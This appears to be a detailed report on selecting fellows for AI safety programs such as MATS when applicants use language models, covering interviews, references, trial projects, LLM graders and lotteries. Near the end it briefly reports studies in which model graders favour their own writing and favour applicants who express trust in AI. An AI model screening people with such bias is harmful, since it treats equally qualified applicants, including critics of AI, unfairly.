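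4. **Set the pass mark well above the model's best score.** If the program has run a strategy *n* times, the chance that one more run beats all of them is 1 in *n* + 1. After 20 runs that is about 5%, which sounds safe. But if 180 of 600 applicants submit the model's output, about nine of them will beat the program's best run. If each makes three attempts and submits the best, about 23 will. One way to add a margin is to use the score the model reaches with several times the applicants' time limit. Anthropic's open challenge invited people to get in touch if they beat 1,487 cycles, which Opus 4.5 had needed 11.5 hours to reach. If past fellows using AI can't clear the mark either, the program should change the task or question applicants about their work instead.

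5. **Repeat the runs after every major model release.** Hume could test Claude models before anyone else had them, but a fellowship has to wait for the release, which may come while applications are open. It should keep its prompts and scoring code ready to rerun within a day, and record when each applicant submits. If the new model passes, scores from before its release are still usable, and the program can question later applicants about their work before relying on their scores.

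## Interviews, references and trial projects

Interviews, references and trial projects all depend on someone who has watched the applicant think or work, so applicants have fewer chances to substitute a language model's work for their own. Because these methods also take a lot of people's time, fellowships use them late in the selection process. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS lets mentors choose which applicants to their own streams to interview or test, and it contacts referees only for selected candidates.

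### A structured interview for researchers

A structured interview (validity .42, against .19 for an unstructured one) requires a program to write the questions, the follow-ups and the standard for a good answer in advance. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites reviews finding that standardization can make interviewers' scores more reliable and easier to compare. It also cites advice from the psychologists Highhouse and Brooks to split the judgment into parts, agree on standards in advance and average independent raters' scores.

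Here is a question that a program could ask applicants for empirical research:

*A team trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to detect when the model is lying. Half of the test statements are lies, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on new statements from the same dataset. The team concludes that it has found how the model represents lying. What else could explain the result, and what would you do with one more week?*

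After five minutes, the interviewer tells every applicant that accuracy falls to 60% on statements about a different subject, then asks what they now believe.

| Score | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts the team's conclusion, or doubts it without giving a reason |
| 2 | Raises a general worry, such as too little data, but can't connect it to this experiment |
| 3 | Gives one specific alternative, for example that the classifier detects the wording of false statements, and a test for it |
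| 4 | Gives several alternatives, picks the test that best separates them, and explains what each result would mean |
| 5 | Does all this, then uses the new fact to revise the original view, and says what result would end the project |

The question suits newcomers because it describes the whole experiment. Interviewers could also ask experienced applicants to describe a result they once believed and how they learned it was wrong. Two people should practice scoring on a few recorded interviews, then score each answer separately before discussing it.

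The interviews at MATS have been much looser. One applicant to the summer 2024 round got interview invitations from twelve mentors and acceptances from five, which was unusually many. Most of the interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors usually asked for research ideas on a question they planned to study, then pressed the applicant to make the ideas more concrete. They also talked about career plans, practical arrangements and sometimes machine learning. Some mentors asked nothing and offered to answer questions instead. No one asked the applicant how they had handled a past difficulty.

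These conversations cover an important part of a fellow's job, which many structured interviews don't. But two applicants to the same mentor may discuss different things, so the mentor has to compare impressions. One mentor planned to interview nine people for a single place. The highest scorer of nine is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean score. If the interview has a validity of .42, that person would perform about 0.6 standard deviations better than someone chosen at random from the nine. With a validity of .19, the gain would be only about 0.3. Both estimates are somewhat too high, because nine people picked from 200 differ less than applicants in general.

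A mentor could keep the research discussion and still gain most of the benefit of structure by giving every applicant the same research problem and the same two follow-up questions, and writing down a score before the next call. The MATS selection analysis contains no interview scores, so nobody can check how well either kind of interview has predicted mentors' ratings.

### How language models reach interviews

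Before an interview, an applicant can have a language model predict the questions and draft answers to rehearse. This works best when the applicant knows the topic in advance, and some of the 2024 mentors sent applicants the topics or suggested readings. An applicant could now arrive with a dozen plausible research ideas and practiced replies to the obvious objections. During a video call, the applicant can type the questions into a model, or feed it the call's audio, and read its answers from the screen.

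In the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, 27% of hiring professionals felt confident that they could tell real skill from AI help. That was only about six people out of 22, so the true share among similar professionals could easily be anywhere from 13% to 48%. The survey also didn't test whether the confident interviewers were any better at telling the difference. The comments are more useful than the percentage. One respondent had hired someone who was very well prepared for the interview but whose work fell short of the expected level. Another suspected that some answers came from a model but found this hard to prove.

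Giving applicants new material during the call, such as a short result to read, stops them from relying on prepared answers, and meeting in person stops live prompting, but neither remedy stops both. Follow-up questions help against both because applicants have to defend a particular choice they made a minute earlier, and a pause to consult a model becomes noticeable. This advantage may not last on video calls, since a model with access to the live conversation can generate answers to the follow-up questions too. No one appears to have measured how much validity any of these remedies restores.

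In the same survey, 84% of the 56 university educators had also started using oral exams and interviews or were using them more. Among the employers who described how they had changed their criteria, the most common change was to watch candidates work with AI, for example by asking them to share their screen while they prompt a model.

Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched during live coding raised stress and lowered performance. An interviewer who wants to assess reasoning rather than calmness can leave the applicant alone with the material for ten minutes. This is safest in person, because on a video call the applicant could use a language model during that time.

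A program that recruits worldwide can't fly in everyone. It could meet only the applicants near the final cut-off in person, or ask former fellows in other cities to sit with applicants during the call. Otherwise, it could openly allow applicants to use a model and score what they do with it.

### Interviews conducted by AI

A program could also have an AI conduct structured interviews. Each one costs little, so the program could interview hundreds of applicants rather than a few dozen.

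In the largest study, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. According to an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' and still responded to what each applicant said. They link this to the AI interviews collecting more relevant information.

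Job starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same percentage, so people who started work were about as likely to stay a month whichever interview they had. By these measures, the firm hired more people of similar quality, which is valuable to an employer with many vacancies. A fellowship with 120 places can't make more offers, so it would benefit only if AI interviews ranked applicants better, which this result doesn't show. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports two practical problems: technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them.

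*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied hiring for junior technical jobs, which are closer to a fellowship. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed a 30–40 minute interview with an AI. Some recruiters saw a report on the interview, and others saw only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen each finalist passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of the rest. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants, found a difference of 20 points, but the interval includes zero.

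The most likely explanation is that the interview checks the claims on the résumé. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no sign of competence. A human expert reviewed 60 recordings and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a skill was present. In older data from the same platform, adding the AI's report raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from .62 to .79 for junior candidates, and from .78 to .86 for the others. Like junior candidates, fellowship applicants have short records, so an interview may add the most for them.

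However, the outcome in all these comparisons is performance in another interview, and Aka and colleagues have no data on job performance. A confident speaker could do well in both interviews and badly at work. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer. Applicants also take the interview alone at a computer, where a second model could supply their answers. The platform gives each session an automated proctoring score, but the accuracy check covered only skill ratings, not the detection of cheating.

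The larger risk is that applicants drop out. In both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, about 75% of those invited didn't complete the AI interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured the loss directly among more than 3,000 job applicants. The trial compared live online interviews with "asynchronous" ones, in which applicants record answers to set questions with no human or AI interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, compared with no interview. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off. According to the trial's registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment*, applicants in the comparison group only had to confirm that they were still interested, so part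 of the drop probably reflects the effort any extra stage takes.

A loss of that size can cancel the benefit of a better score. Suppose a program has 600 applicants for 120 places and a work sample with a validity of .33. Selecting on the work sample gives a gain of about 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a structured interview could raise the validity to .47, but if 53% of the applicants leave, the program must choose 120 people from 282, and the gain is only about 0.43. That assumes people leave at random, and if those who left were 0.1 standard deviations better than average, the gain would fall to about 0.32. The interview is worth adding here only if fewer than about half of the applicants leave, and the limit is lower if stronger applicants are more likely to leave.

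Fellowship applicants have usually spent hours on the application already and want a particular program, so fewer of them should drop out. A program could test this by requiring the interview for a random half of its applicants, then comparing how many in each half continue and how well those who continue had scored earlier.

### References

A referee may have watched the applicant work for months, which an interviewer cannot do. MATS has analyzed who applicants' referees were, but not what the referees wrote.

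MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the referees of summer 2026 applicants by workplace. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. For cohort 9.0, MATS could also compare fellows' referees with how mentors rated the fellows.

| Type of referee | Ranked in summer 2026, with and without | Average mentor rating in cohort 9.0, with and without | Fellows with this type |
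|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6%, 7.2% | 7.65, 7.31 | 32 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3%, 7.1% | 7.18, 7.67 | 40 |
| AI industry | 10.2%, 8.3% | 7.19, 7.52 | 21 |
| University, other science | 9.7%, 8.3% | 7.90, 7.38 | 9 |
| Government or policy | 12.2%, 8.3% | 7.30, 7.45 | 5 |
| Other industry | 4.4%, 9.2% | 7.15, 7.46 | 5 |

Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization got slightly better ratings, but adding this information to the central reviewers' scores barely improved the prediction of ratings (R² was .18 with or without it). The reviewers had already scored motivation to work on AI safety, which probably captures much of the same information. With 59 fellows, the result can't rule out a modest independent correlation of up to about .25. Compensation may also hide some of the predictive value of having such a referee.

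MATS recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a referee from the field. The evidence doesn't support this. Streams already favor these applicants, and the table gives no reason to think they should do so more strongly. (MATS also writes that government referees went with lower chances of being ranked, when its own table shows the opposite.)

Judging applicants by their referees' prominence would also be unfair to outsiders. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants, or 11%, had a referee from an AI safety organization. Getting one usually means having already worked with someone in the field, which is easier in Berkeley or London than in most of the world. Of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked, 140 had no such referee. A program that relied heavily on these connections would miss many of the newcomers it hopes to find.

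Referees' comments may still be informative, as they were for the biomedical PhD students at the University of North Carolina. MATS could test this with little extra work, because it already collects referees' answers. It would need to score each reference before the program starts and compare the scores with mentors' ratings afterwards.

A model can write a warm and fluent letter from a few notes, and so can an applicant whose busy professor asks for a draft. The praise in a letter is therefore weak evidence, whoever wrote it. MATS avoids part of the problem by sending referees a form with its own questions, so that they don't have to prepare a letter. The best questions for such a form ask for facts and comparisons that only the referee has:

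- How many people at this stage have you supervised, and where does this person rank among them?
- What did this person do on the project that nobody told them to do?
- When did they last change their mind about a result, and why?

A referee can still exaggerate, or have a model expand a short answer, but the referee is then responsible for any false statement. A phone call makes exaggeration harder because the caller can ask for details. Calling two referees for each of 200 finalists, at 15 minutes per call, would take 100 hours, so a program might call only about finalists near the cut-off.

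Fellowships could also give one another better references by asking mentors the same questions. A later program could then compare an applicant with hundreds of other fellows. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS listed standardized mentor evaluations among six ways to improve the supply of talent. These evaluations would still have the usual faults of mentor ratings, including the halo effect, and would exist only for people who had already got into a program.

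### Neel Nanda's selection for MATS

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, runs the most thorough trial in AI safety. He selects his MATS fellows separately from the program's other fellows and relies on research tasks instead of interviews.

In the round of Neel Nanda's MATS applications that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent Nanda a write-up and could spend up to two more hours on a summary. The best 32 or so entered a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time learning, reading and small projects followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picked about eight people, largely on their sprint results, for twelve weeks of in-person research. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025)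 announced another five-week phase of the same size for February and March 2026.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Nanda looks for clear writing, technical skill, skepticism, pragmatism, concern for the truth, and taste in choosing problems and deciding what to do next. He accepts earlier work but holds it to a higher standard.

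MATS has a general ban on language models, but he strongly recommends them for code, writing and anything else, because he wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would really use. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless model output.

This rule is easy to enforce and suits the job, but the models have changed since August 2025. By early 2026, METR's time horizon for a leading model was about as long as Nanda's task. Open research is harder for models than METR's tasks, but an applicant may now get a respectable write-up with little effort. The first stage therefore probably distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones less well than it did. Asking for something new helps, because applicants who hand the task to the same few models are likely to submit similar projects. Nanda could also question the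 best applicants about their choices before offering them a place in the five-week phase.

Nearly all of Nanda's recent fellows had reportedly published a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first author, and seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at the companies that build the most advanced models. Five of the eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort had almost no earlier experience in the field, which suggests that the process finds people whose résumés would not have stood out. But fellows get an experienced supervisor who helps them choose the problem and design the experiments, and that alone could account for many of the papers. Nanda considers his assessments of applicants very noisy.

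In summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's regular selection process. Streams ranked five of the nine who had passed the central scoring stage and eight of the 14 who had failed it, so the central score made no visible difference to whether trainees were ranked. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the same stage.

MATS's score sets the bar, so its claim that the score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar is true by definition. Five weeks of research may have revealed ability that the score missed. Many of the rankings may also have been Nanda's own, and other mentors may have trusted his choice. In any case, the 14 are too few to support much of a conclusion, and mentors had not yet rated them.

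Better evidence could come from the people who do the sprint but don't continue, about 24 in each round. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found another MATS mentor. If he recorded a score for every sprint, independent readers could grade everyone's research two years later. Six rounds would include about 144 people who never had the twelve weeks of supervision, so the comparison would come much closer to showing what the sprint predicts.

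### Why a longer trial should predict better

A longer trial gives the mentor more observations, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. If a score for one day's work has reliability r, the average over k days has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The trial's validity is the *match* multiplied by the square root of this reliability. The match is the correlation between how well people typically do in the trial and how well they later do as fellows. A longer trial can also have a better match, because it can include choosing a problem, recovering from a failed experiment and responding to advice. The table assumes that one day's score has a reliability of .30.

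| Days of work | Validity if the match is .60 | Validity if the match is .80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .44 |
| 2 | .41 | .54 |
| 5 | .50 | .66 |
| 10 | .54 | .72 |
| 25 | .57 | .77 |

Most of the benefit comes in the first week. With a match of .60, going from one day to five adds .17, while going from five to 25 adds only about .08. Making the trial more like the fellowship helps more than making it very long.

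These numbers are illustrations, and they overstate how informative long trials are. The formula treats the days as independent samples, but ten days on one project are not independent. If the applicant picks a problem that turns out to be impossible, that hurts the results of all ten days. Two five-day projects would be more informative than one ten-day project, and a second judge would help because one mentor's prejudices don't average out over time.

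Working in pairs also makes it harder to judge each person. If partners contribute equally and their abilities are unrelated, even a perfect measure of the pair's work correlates only .71 with one partner's ability. Nanda's trainees have a say in whom they work with, and strong people may choose each other, which would make the pair's result a better guide to each partner's ability. A program can change partners halfway through or talk to each person separately about what they did.

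A longer trial also helps mentors assess applicants who use language models. Over two weeks, a mentor can ask every few days why the applicant dropped one experiment and trusted the result of another. An applicant who only relays a model's answers will struggle to keep explaining these choices. The trial will also rightly favor applicants who use agents well.

### What a trial costs

If all 2,200 MATS applicants spent 12 unpaid hours on a research task, they would work 26,400 hours, which is about 13 years of full-time work, or 220 hours for each of the 120 places. Nanda tries to make the task worthwhile for people he rejects. Some have told him that they enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career, but those who felt they had wasted their time are less likely to write to him.

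A trial also excludes people for reasons unrelated to research ability. A two-week full-time sprint would use up most of a typical employee's annual holiday. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time, that his evening events in Britain suit Asian time zones badly, and that some participants find the competition very stressful. Limits on hours, like long tasks, favor people with more free time, because nobody can check whether an applicant spent 12 hours or 40.

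Trial projects also take up mentors' time. Two people who each spent half an hour on every write-up would need 2,200 hours between them to read them all, or 200 hours if they read only those from 200 finalists. Supervising a trial takes even longer, and the mentor could have spent that time on fellows already admitted.

It therefore makes sense to hold trials late and pay for them. MATS's separate residency program gives shortlisted applicants either an interview or a paid work test. At the fellowship's stipend of $1,600 for a 40-hour week, paying 200 finalists for 12 hours each would cost $96,000, the same as five fellows' stipends. If the trial had a validity of .33 and the program took the best 120 of the 200, the average fellow would be at most about 0.2 standard deviations better. That gain is modest, but giving trials only to the 60 or so people whose other scores leave the decision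 open would reduce the cost to about $29,000. Letting them spread the 12 hours over several weeks would allow applicants who can work only in the evenings to take part.

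## Putting the stages together and checking that they work

Interviews and trial projects are the methods least affected by applicants' use of language models, but they take too much staff time to use on 2,200 people. The process below chooses 120 fellows in four stages, each requiring more time from fewer applicants.

### A process for 2,200 applicants

Applicants begin with a 90-minute form. They list what they have done, give links and the names of people who can confirm it, and describe one piece of work in detail. They may use a language model to write their answers, because reviewers give no credit for the prose. A language model grades the forms. Then a person spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 lowest-graded forms and rejects about 730 applicants who clearly don't fit.

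The other 1,470 applicants do a two-hour task with any AI tools they like. Those in the empirical track might get a dataset and an AI agent's analysis of it, and have to find and correct several mistakes in the analysis. The program has already checked that current models fail the task on their own. A computer scores the answers, and the best 200 applicants go on to the next stage.

These 200 applicants choose up to three streams, answer one short question for each, and have a 40-minute structured interview. They spend 15 minutes explaining decisions they made in the task and 25 minutes discussing, without AI, a research result they haven't seen before. A mentor from the applicant's first-choice stream and a trained former fellow score the interview separately, and referees fill in a short form. The streams do the final ranking because they value different skills. In MATS's data, interpretability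 streams put the most weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the oversight of AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills.

Based on the scores so far, about 90 applicants get offers and 50 are rejected. The 60 applicants in between do a paid 12-hour project, using AI freely, and then answer questions about it for 15 minutes. Thirty of them get places.

| Stage | People | AI rule | Hours each | Applicant hours | Staff hours |
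|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2,200 | Allowed | 1.5 | 3,300 | 83 |
| Research task | 1,570 | Allowed, but the model alone must fail | 2 | 3,140 | 100 |
| Stream answers and interview | 220 | Allowed in the answers, banned in the interview | 4 | 880 | 367 |
| Paid project | 60 | Allowed, with questions afterwards | 12 | 720 | 120 |
| Independent rating of fellows' work | 120 | – | – | – | 240 |
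| Total | | | | 8,040 | 910 |

The task row includes 100 extra people whom the program advances at random, and the interview row includes 20, for reasons explained below. Staff hours include mentors' time. The 100 hours for the task are a guess at the time needed to write and test it. The project also costs about $29,000 in pay.

An applicant who fails the task spends three and a half hours on the process, and one who completes every stage spends about 20, 12 of them paid. MATS currently asks for more unpaid time. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a successful application for autumn 2026 that took 35 to 40 hours, and suggests that 24 would be typical. Answering 14 questions for nine streams took 20 to 25 of the 35 to 40 hours, so limiting applicants to three streams probably saves more time than any other change.

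The number of applicants may also grow. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The same growth here would add fewer than 50 staff hours if the number of interviews stayed fixed, because only the time spent reading forms depends on how many people apply.

### A coarse screen or a fine ranking

This process uses the form only to remove the weakest third. A program could instead rank everyone by their form and give the task to the top 400, which would save applicants more than 2,000 hours.

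Which layout leads to better fellows depends on how valid the form is. Suppose the task has a validity of .30 and the interview .35, and scores on the form, task and interview are unrelated among applicants. Both layouts interview 200 people and admit the best 120. The gain from selection is then the sum of each stage's validity times the average score of the people who pass it. The table shows this gain in standard deviations.

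| Validity of the form | Form removes the weakest third | Form keeps the top 400 |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| .10 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The fine ranking is better only if the form's validity is above about .27. Sackett and colleagues put questionnaires about past experience, scored by judgment, at .22, and that was before applicants could have a model write their answers. The coarse screen also loses much less if the form turns out to be worthless. (Both layouts would do slightly better if the program carried earlier scores forward.)

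MATS cut more deeply than this in summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that the first screen removed only 10% of applicants, but the composite score then removed 60% of the rest. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of the empirical applicants who reached the third stage into tenths by composite score. Streams ranked 22 of the 58 people in the top tenth and 20 of the 57 in the next, so people in the top tenth were only slightly more likely to be ranked.

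MATS also concludes that people in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked", and recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of this group. But its own table shows that streams ranked 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three tenths, and those 32 were a quarter of everyone ranked. Some of them may have advanced by special routes, so the rule might lose fewer than 32 ordinary applicants, but the data don't support a hard cutoff at that level.

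Peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offers better evidence that a first look can at least identify the weakest applicants. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed papers submitted in 2014 and found that reviewers' scores correlated with the later impact of rejected papers but not with the citations of accepted ones. In 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Mistakes are most common near a cut-off, and a screen that removes only the weakest third of applicants puts the cut-off where there are few future fellows.

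### Language models as graders

A program with thousands of forms to grade will want a language model's help. MATS used one at two stages, for the composite score and to advise each stream on each of its applicants. The streams still made their own decisions. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the model's advice with those decisions for 9,143 applicant-stream pairs.

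| Model's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |

Overall, streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants whom the model recommended, compared with 2.8% of all their applicants. The model recommended 91% of all applicant-stream pairs, and no model that recommended so many could have raised the 3.0% much. It recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams ranked, but random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of them.

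The model's advice was most useful for rejecting applicants. If streams had skipped everyone the model advised against, they would have cut their reading by 9% and missed 2% of the people they ranked. All six of those people applied to three streams, one of which ranked three of the 11 applicants it was advised to reject, so a program should check the advice stream by stream. The whole table corresponds to an AUC of about .64, which may overstate the model's accuracy because the streams had read its advice.

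The exact weights in a composite score matter little. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the official weights predicted streams' rankings with an AUC of .674, and equal weights did so with .675. Weights fitted to the data reached .710, but they were tested on the same people used to fit them. Staff time is better spent improving the scores that go into the composite. Human reviewers' scores predicted mentors' ratings much better than a model's simple counts of skills did, though MATS calls that comparison unfair.

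Grading with a model can also give an advantage to applicants who wrote with the same model. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Several models wrote new summaries for the résumés, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for quality, the larger models favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. In simulated shortlists, applicants who had used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen than equally qualified people who had written their own summaries.

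Those tests made the model choose between two descriptions of the same person that differed almost only in style. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score cover letters by eleven models on a ten-point scale. The most favored writer gained an average of 0.45 points when the evaluator saw only the letter. When the evaluator also saw the résumé, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points, and no model favored its own letters by more than 0.22. The stronger and weaker groups of candidates differed by 2.25 points on their résumés alone. In the worst combination of writers, the choice of model still pushed about two of 25 strong candidates off the shortlist. Models wrote all of these letters, so the study doesn't show how people who write their own would fare.

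A small advantage matters most when a screen passes few applicants. If using the favored model is worth 0.15 standard deviations, it raises an average applicant's chance of passing by about 8% in relative terms when the screen keeps two-thirds of applicants, and by about 35% when it keeps only 5.5%.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the two scores to 30 and 23. But small models are weaker judges, so the vote could reduce the accuracy of grading along with its bias. Showing the grader a list of checkable facts instead of the applicant's prose addresses the problem more directly and fits the form described above.

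AI safety programs have another reason to check their graders. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that models screening résumés can favor candidates who express trust in AI over equally qualified skeptics. Many applicants to a safety fellowship will have written about why AI systems can't yet be trusted, so this bias could count against them.

A program can test for both biases before it opens applications. It can take 50 old forms, have several models rewrite them without changing the facts, and compare the grades. It can then compare the grades the forms get with an added sentence expressing trust in AI and with one expressing doubt. It should repeat both tests whenever it changes the grading model or the material the model sees. In Pagan and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also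 saw résumés.

### Learning from each round

The first requirement is to keep everything: every score for every applicant, including those rejected, with the name of the grader or the model version and prompt. The program can then compare scores with later ratings, although it will need more people than most expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

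n = (2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

Detecting a correlation of .30 takes 85 people, .20 takes 194, and .10 takes 783. MATS's regressions on mentors' ratings had 55 to 67 fellows per cohort. A study of 60 people would miss a true correlation of .20 about two times in three.

Range restriction and noisy ratings make the problem worse. When 5.5% of applicants are selected and the ratings have a reliability of .50, they can shrink a validity of .33 to a correlation of about .09 among fellows. Detecting a correlation that small takes nearly 1,000 fellows, or eight cohorts of 120.

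The easiest solution is to hide the test's scores from everyone who makes decisions. If the test is mostly unrelated to the scores the program does use, the correlation stays near .23 and about 145 fellows are enough. For the first round or two, a program could therefore include a new test in the research task without counting its scores. Applicants should be told that one part doesn't count, but not which one.

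Advancing a few rejected applicants at random lets the program estimate how many good people a stage rejects. In the process above, 100 of the 730 people who fail the form do the task anyway, and nobody handling applications knows which ones they are. Among people who passed the form, about 14% reach the task's cut-off. If 14 of the 100 also reach it, the form isn't picking out people who do well on the task. If none do, the program can be 95% confident that the form rejected fewer than about 22 people who would have reached the cut-off. This takes 200 hours of applicants' time and almost none of the staff's. The 20 extra interviews test the task's cut-off in the same way.

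Applicants advanced at random should be able to win a place if they then do well enough. Giving places to rejected applicants regardless of how they do would test the whole process better, but more slowly. Under the assumptions in the layout table, giving six places a year to randomly chosen applicants who failed the interview would lower the cohort's average performance by only about 0.03 standard deviations. After five rounds there would be 30 such people, barely enough to detect the expected gap in mentors' ratings.

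Dutch medical schools used to admit some applicants they had rejected, because anyone who failed the selection procedure automatically entered a lottery weighted by school grades. Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019), in *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, followed four intakes at one Amsterdam school. Of the 416 selected students, 64% finished their bachelor's degree in three years, compared with 57% of the 169 students rejected on their portfolios and 51% of the 57 rejected after academic tests. Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between selected and rejected students. But because only 57 students had been rejected after the tests, the true gap between them and the selected students could be anywhere from about zero to 27 percentage points, so the tests may have been quite useful.

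MATS partly ran such an experiment when it advanced some applicants by exception. It advanced 14 people with high coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. It also advanced 118 people whom the model had recommended to streams other than Neel Nanda's. MATS reports that streams ranked 13 of these, or 11%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants in the third stage. The composite score alone would therefore have excluded 18 people the streams wanted. But MATS chose these exceptions because something else in their applications looked good, so the results don't show how many of the 892 applicants it did not advance deserved a chance. Advancing a random 100 of those applicants would have given an estimate.

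Finally, the ratings have to be independent of the application, because a mentor who argued for admitting a fellow may expect good work and rate it too highly. The 240 hours in the table allow two researchers from other streams to spend an hour each on every fellow's final work, without seeing the application scores or the mentor's rating. This takes more than a quarter of all staff time, but without it the program can't tell whether the other 670 hours are well spent.

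### Drawing lots among near-equal finalists

Some research funders have stopped trying to rank applicants who are nearly equal. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, awards its small research grants by lottery among all applications that meet a quality threshold. It does this to reduce work for assessors and applicants and to leave less room for unconscious bias, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended*. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the Academy's head said that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily.

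A fellowship place is a bigger prize than a £10,000 grant, so a worse choice matters more. Whether a lottery makes sense depends on how else the program could choose. If it chose the better half of the 60 borderline applicants above by interview score, those fellows would perform only about 0.07 standard deviations better than fellows chosen by lottery. That difference is hardly worth a day of arguing over scores, so a lottery is a good replacement for the argument. But if the paid project has a validity of .33, choosing by project score would beat a lottery by about 0.26 standard deviations, so a lottery is a poor replacement for the new evidence a project provides.

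A lottery therefore makes most sense after the project. The program could accept the top 20 of the 60, reject the bottom 20, and draw lots among the rest for the last 10 places. The expected loss is about 0.07 standard deviations for each of those 10 places. The lottery would allow a fair comparison between people who did and didn't attend, separating the effect of the fellowship from the quality of its applicants. This would take many rounds, since even five rounds, with 50 winners and 50 losers in total, would reliably detect only effects larger than half a standard deviation.

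Lotteries with sharp boundaries bring back some of the arbitrariness they are meant to remove. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, show with real peer review data that changing one review by one point can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. They propose making the chance rise in a straight line with the score:

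chance = slope × score + constant, but never below 0 or above 1.

The program picks the slope, and the constant follows from the number of places. In their example with two places, four candidates get chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Giving candidates different chances also addresses the complaint that lotteries ignore real differences in quality.

A stronger objection to drawing lots for fellowships is that a mentor has to work with the winner for twelve weeks. The program should therefore draw lots only among applicants whom the same mentor would be glad to take. If each mentor has only one or two such applicants, there is little to randomize, and the mentor may as well choose.

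### Signs that a stage has stopped working

Ratings arrive months after the decisions, so a program also needs signs it can see during the round. The simplest sign is scores bunching near the top. In the European Union's main postdoctoral fellowship scheme, the share of proposals below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* attributes the drop to the rapid adoption of language models. Some of it could have other causes, since applications also more than doubled after 2022. A fellowship can also check whether agreement between independent graders is falling, which is another symptom of bunching.

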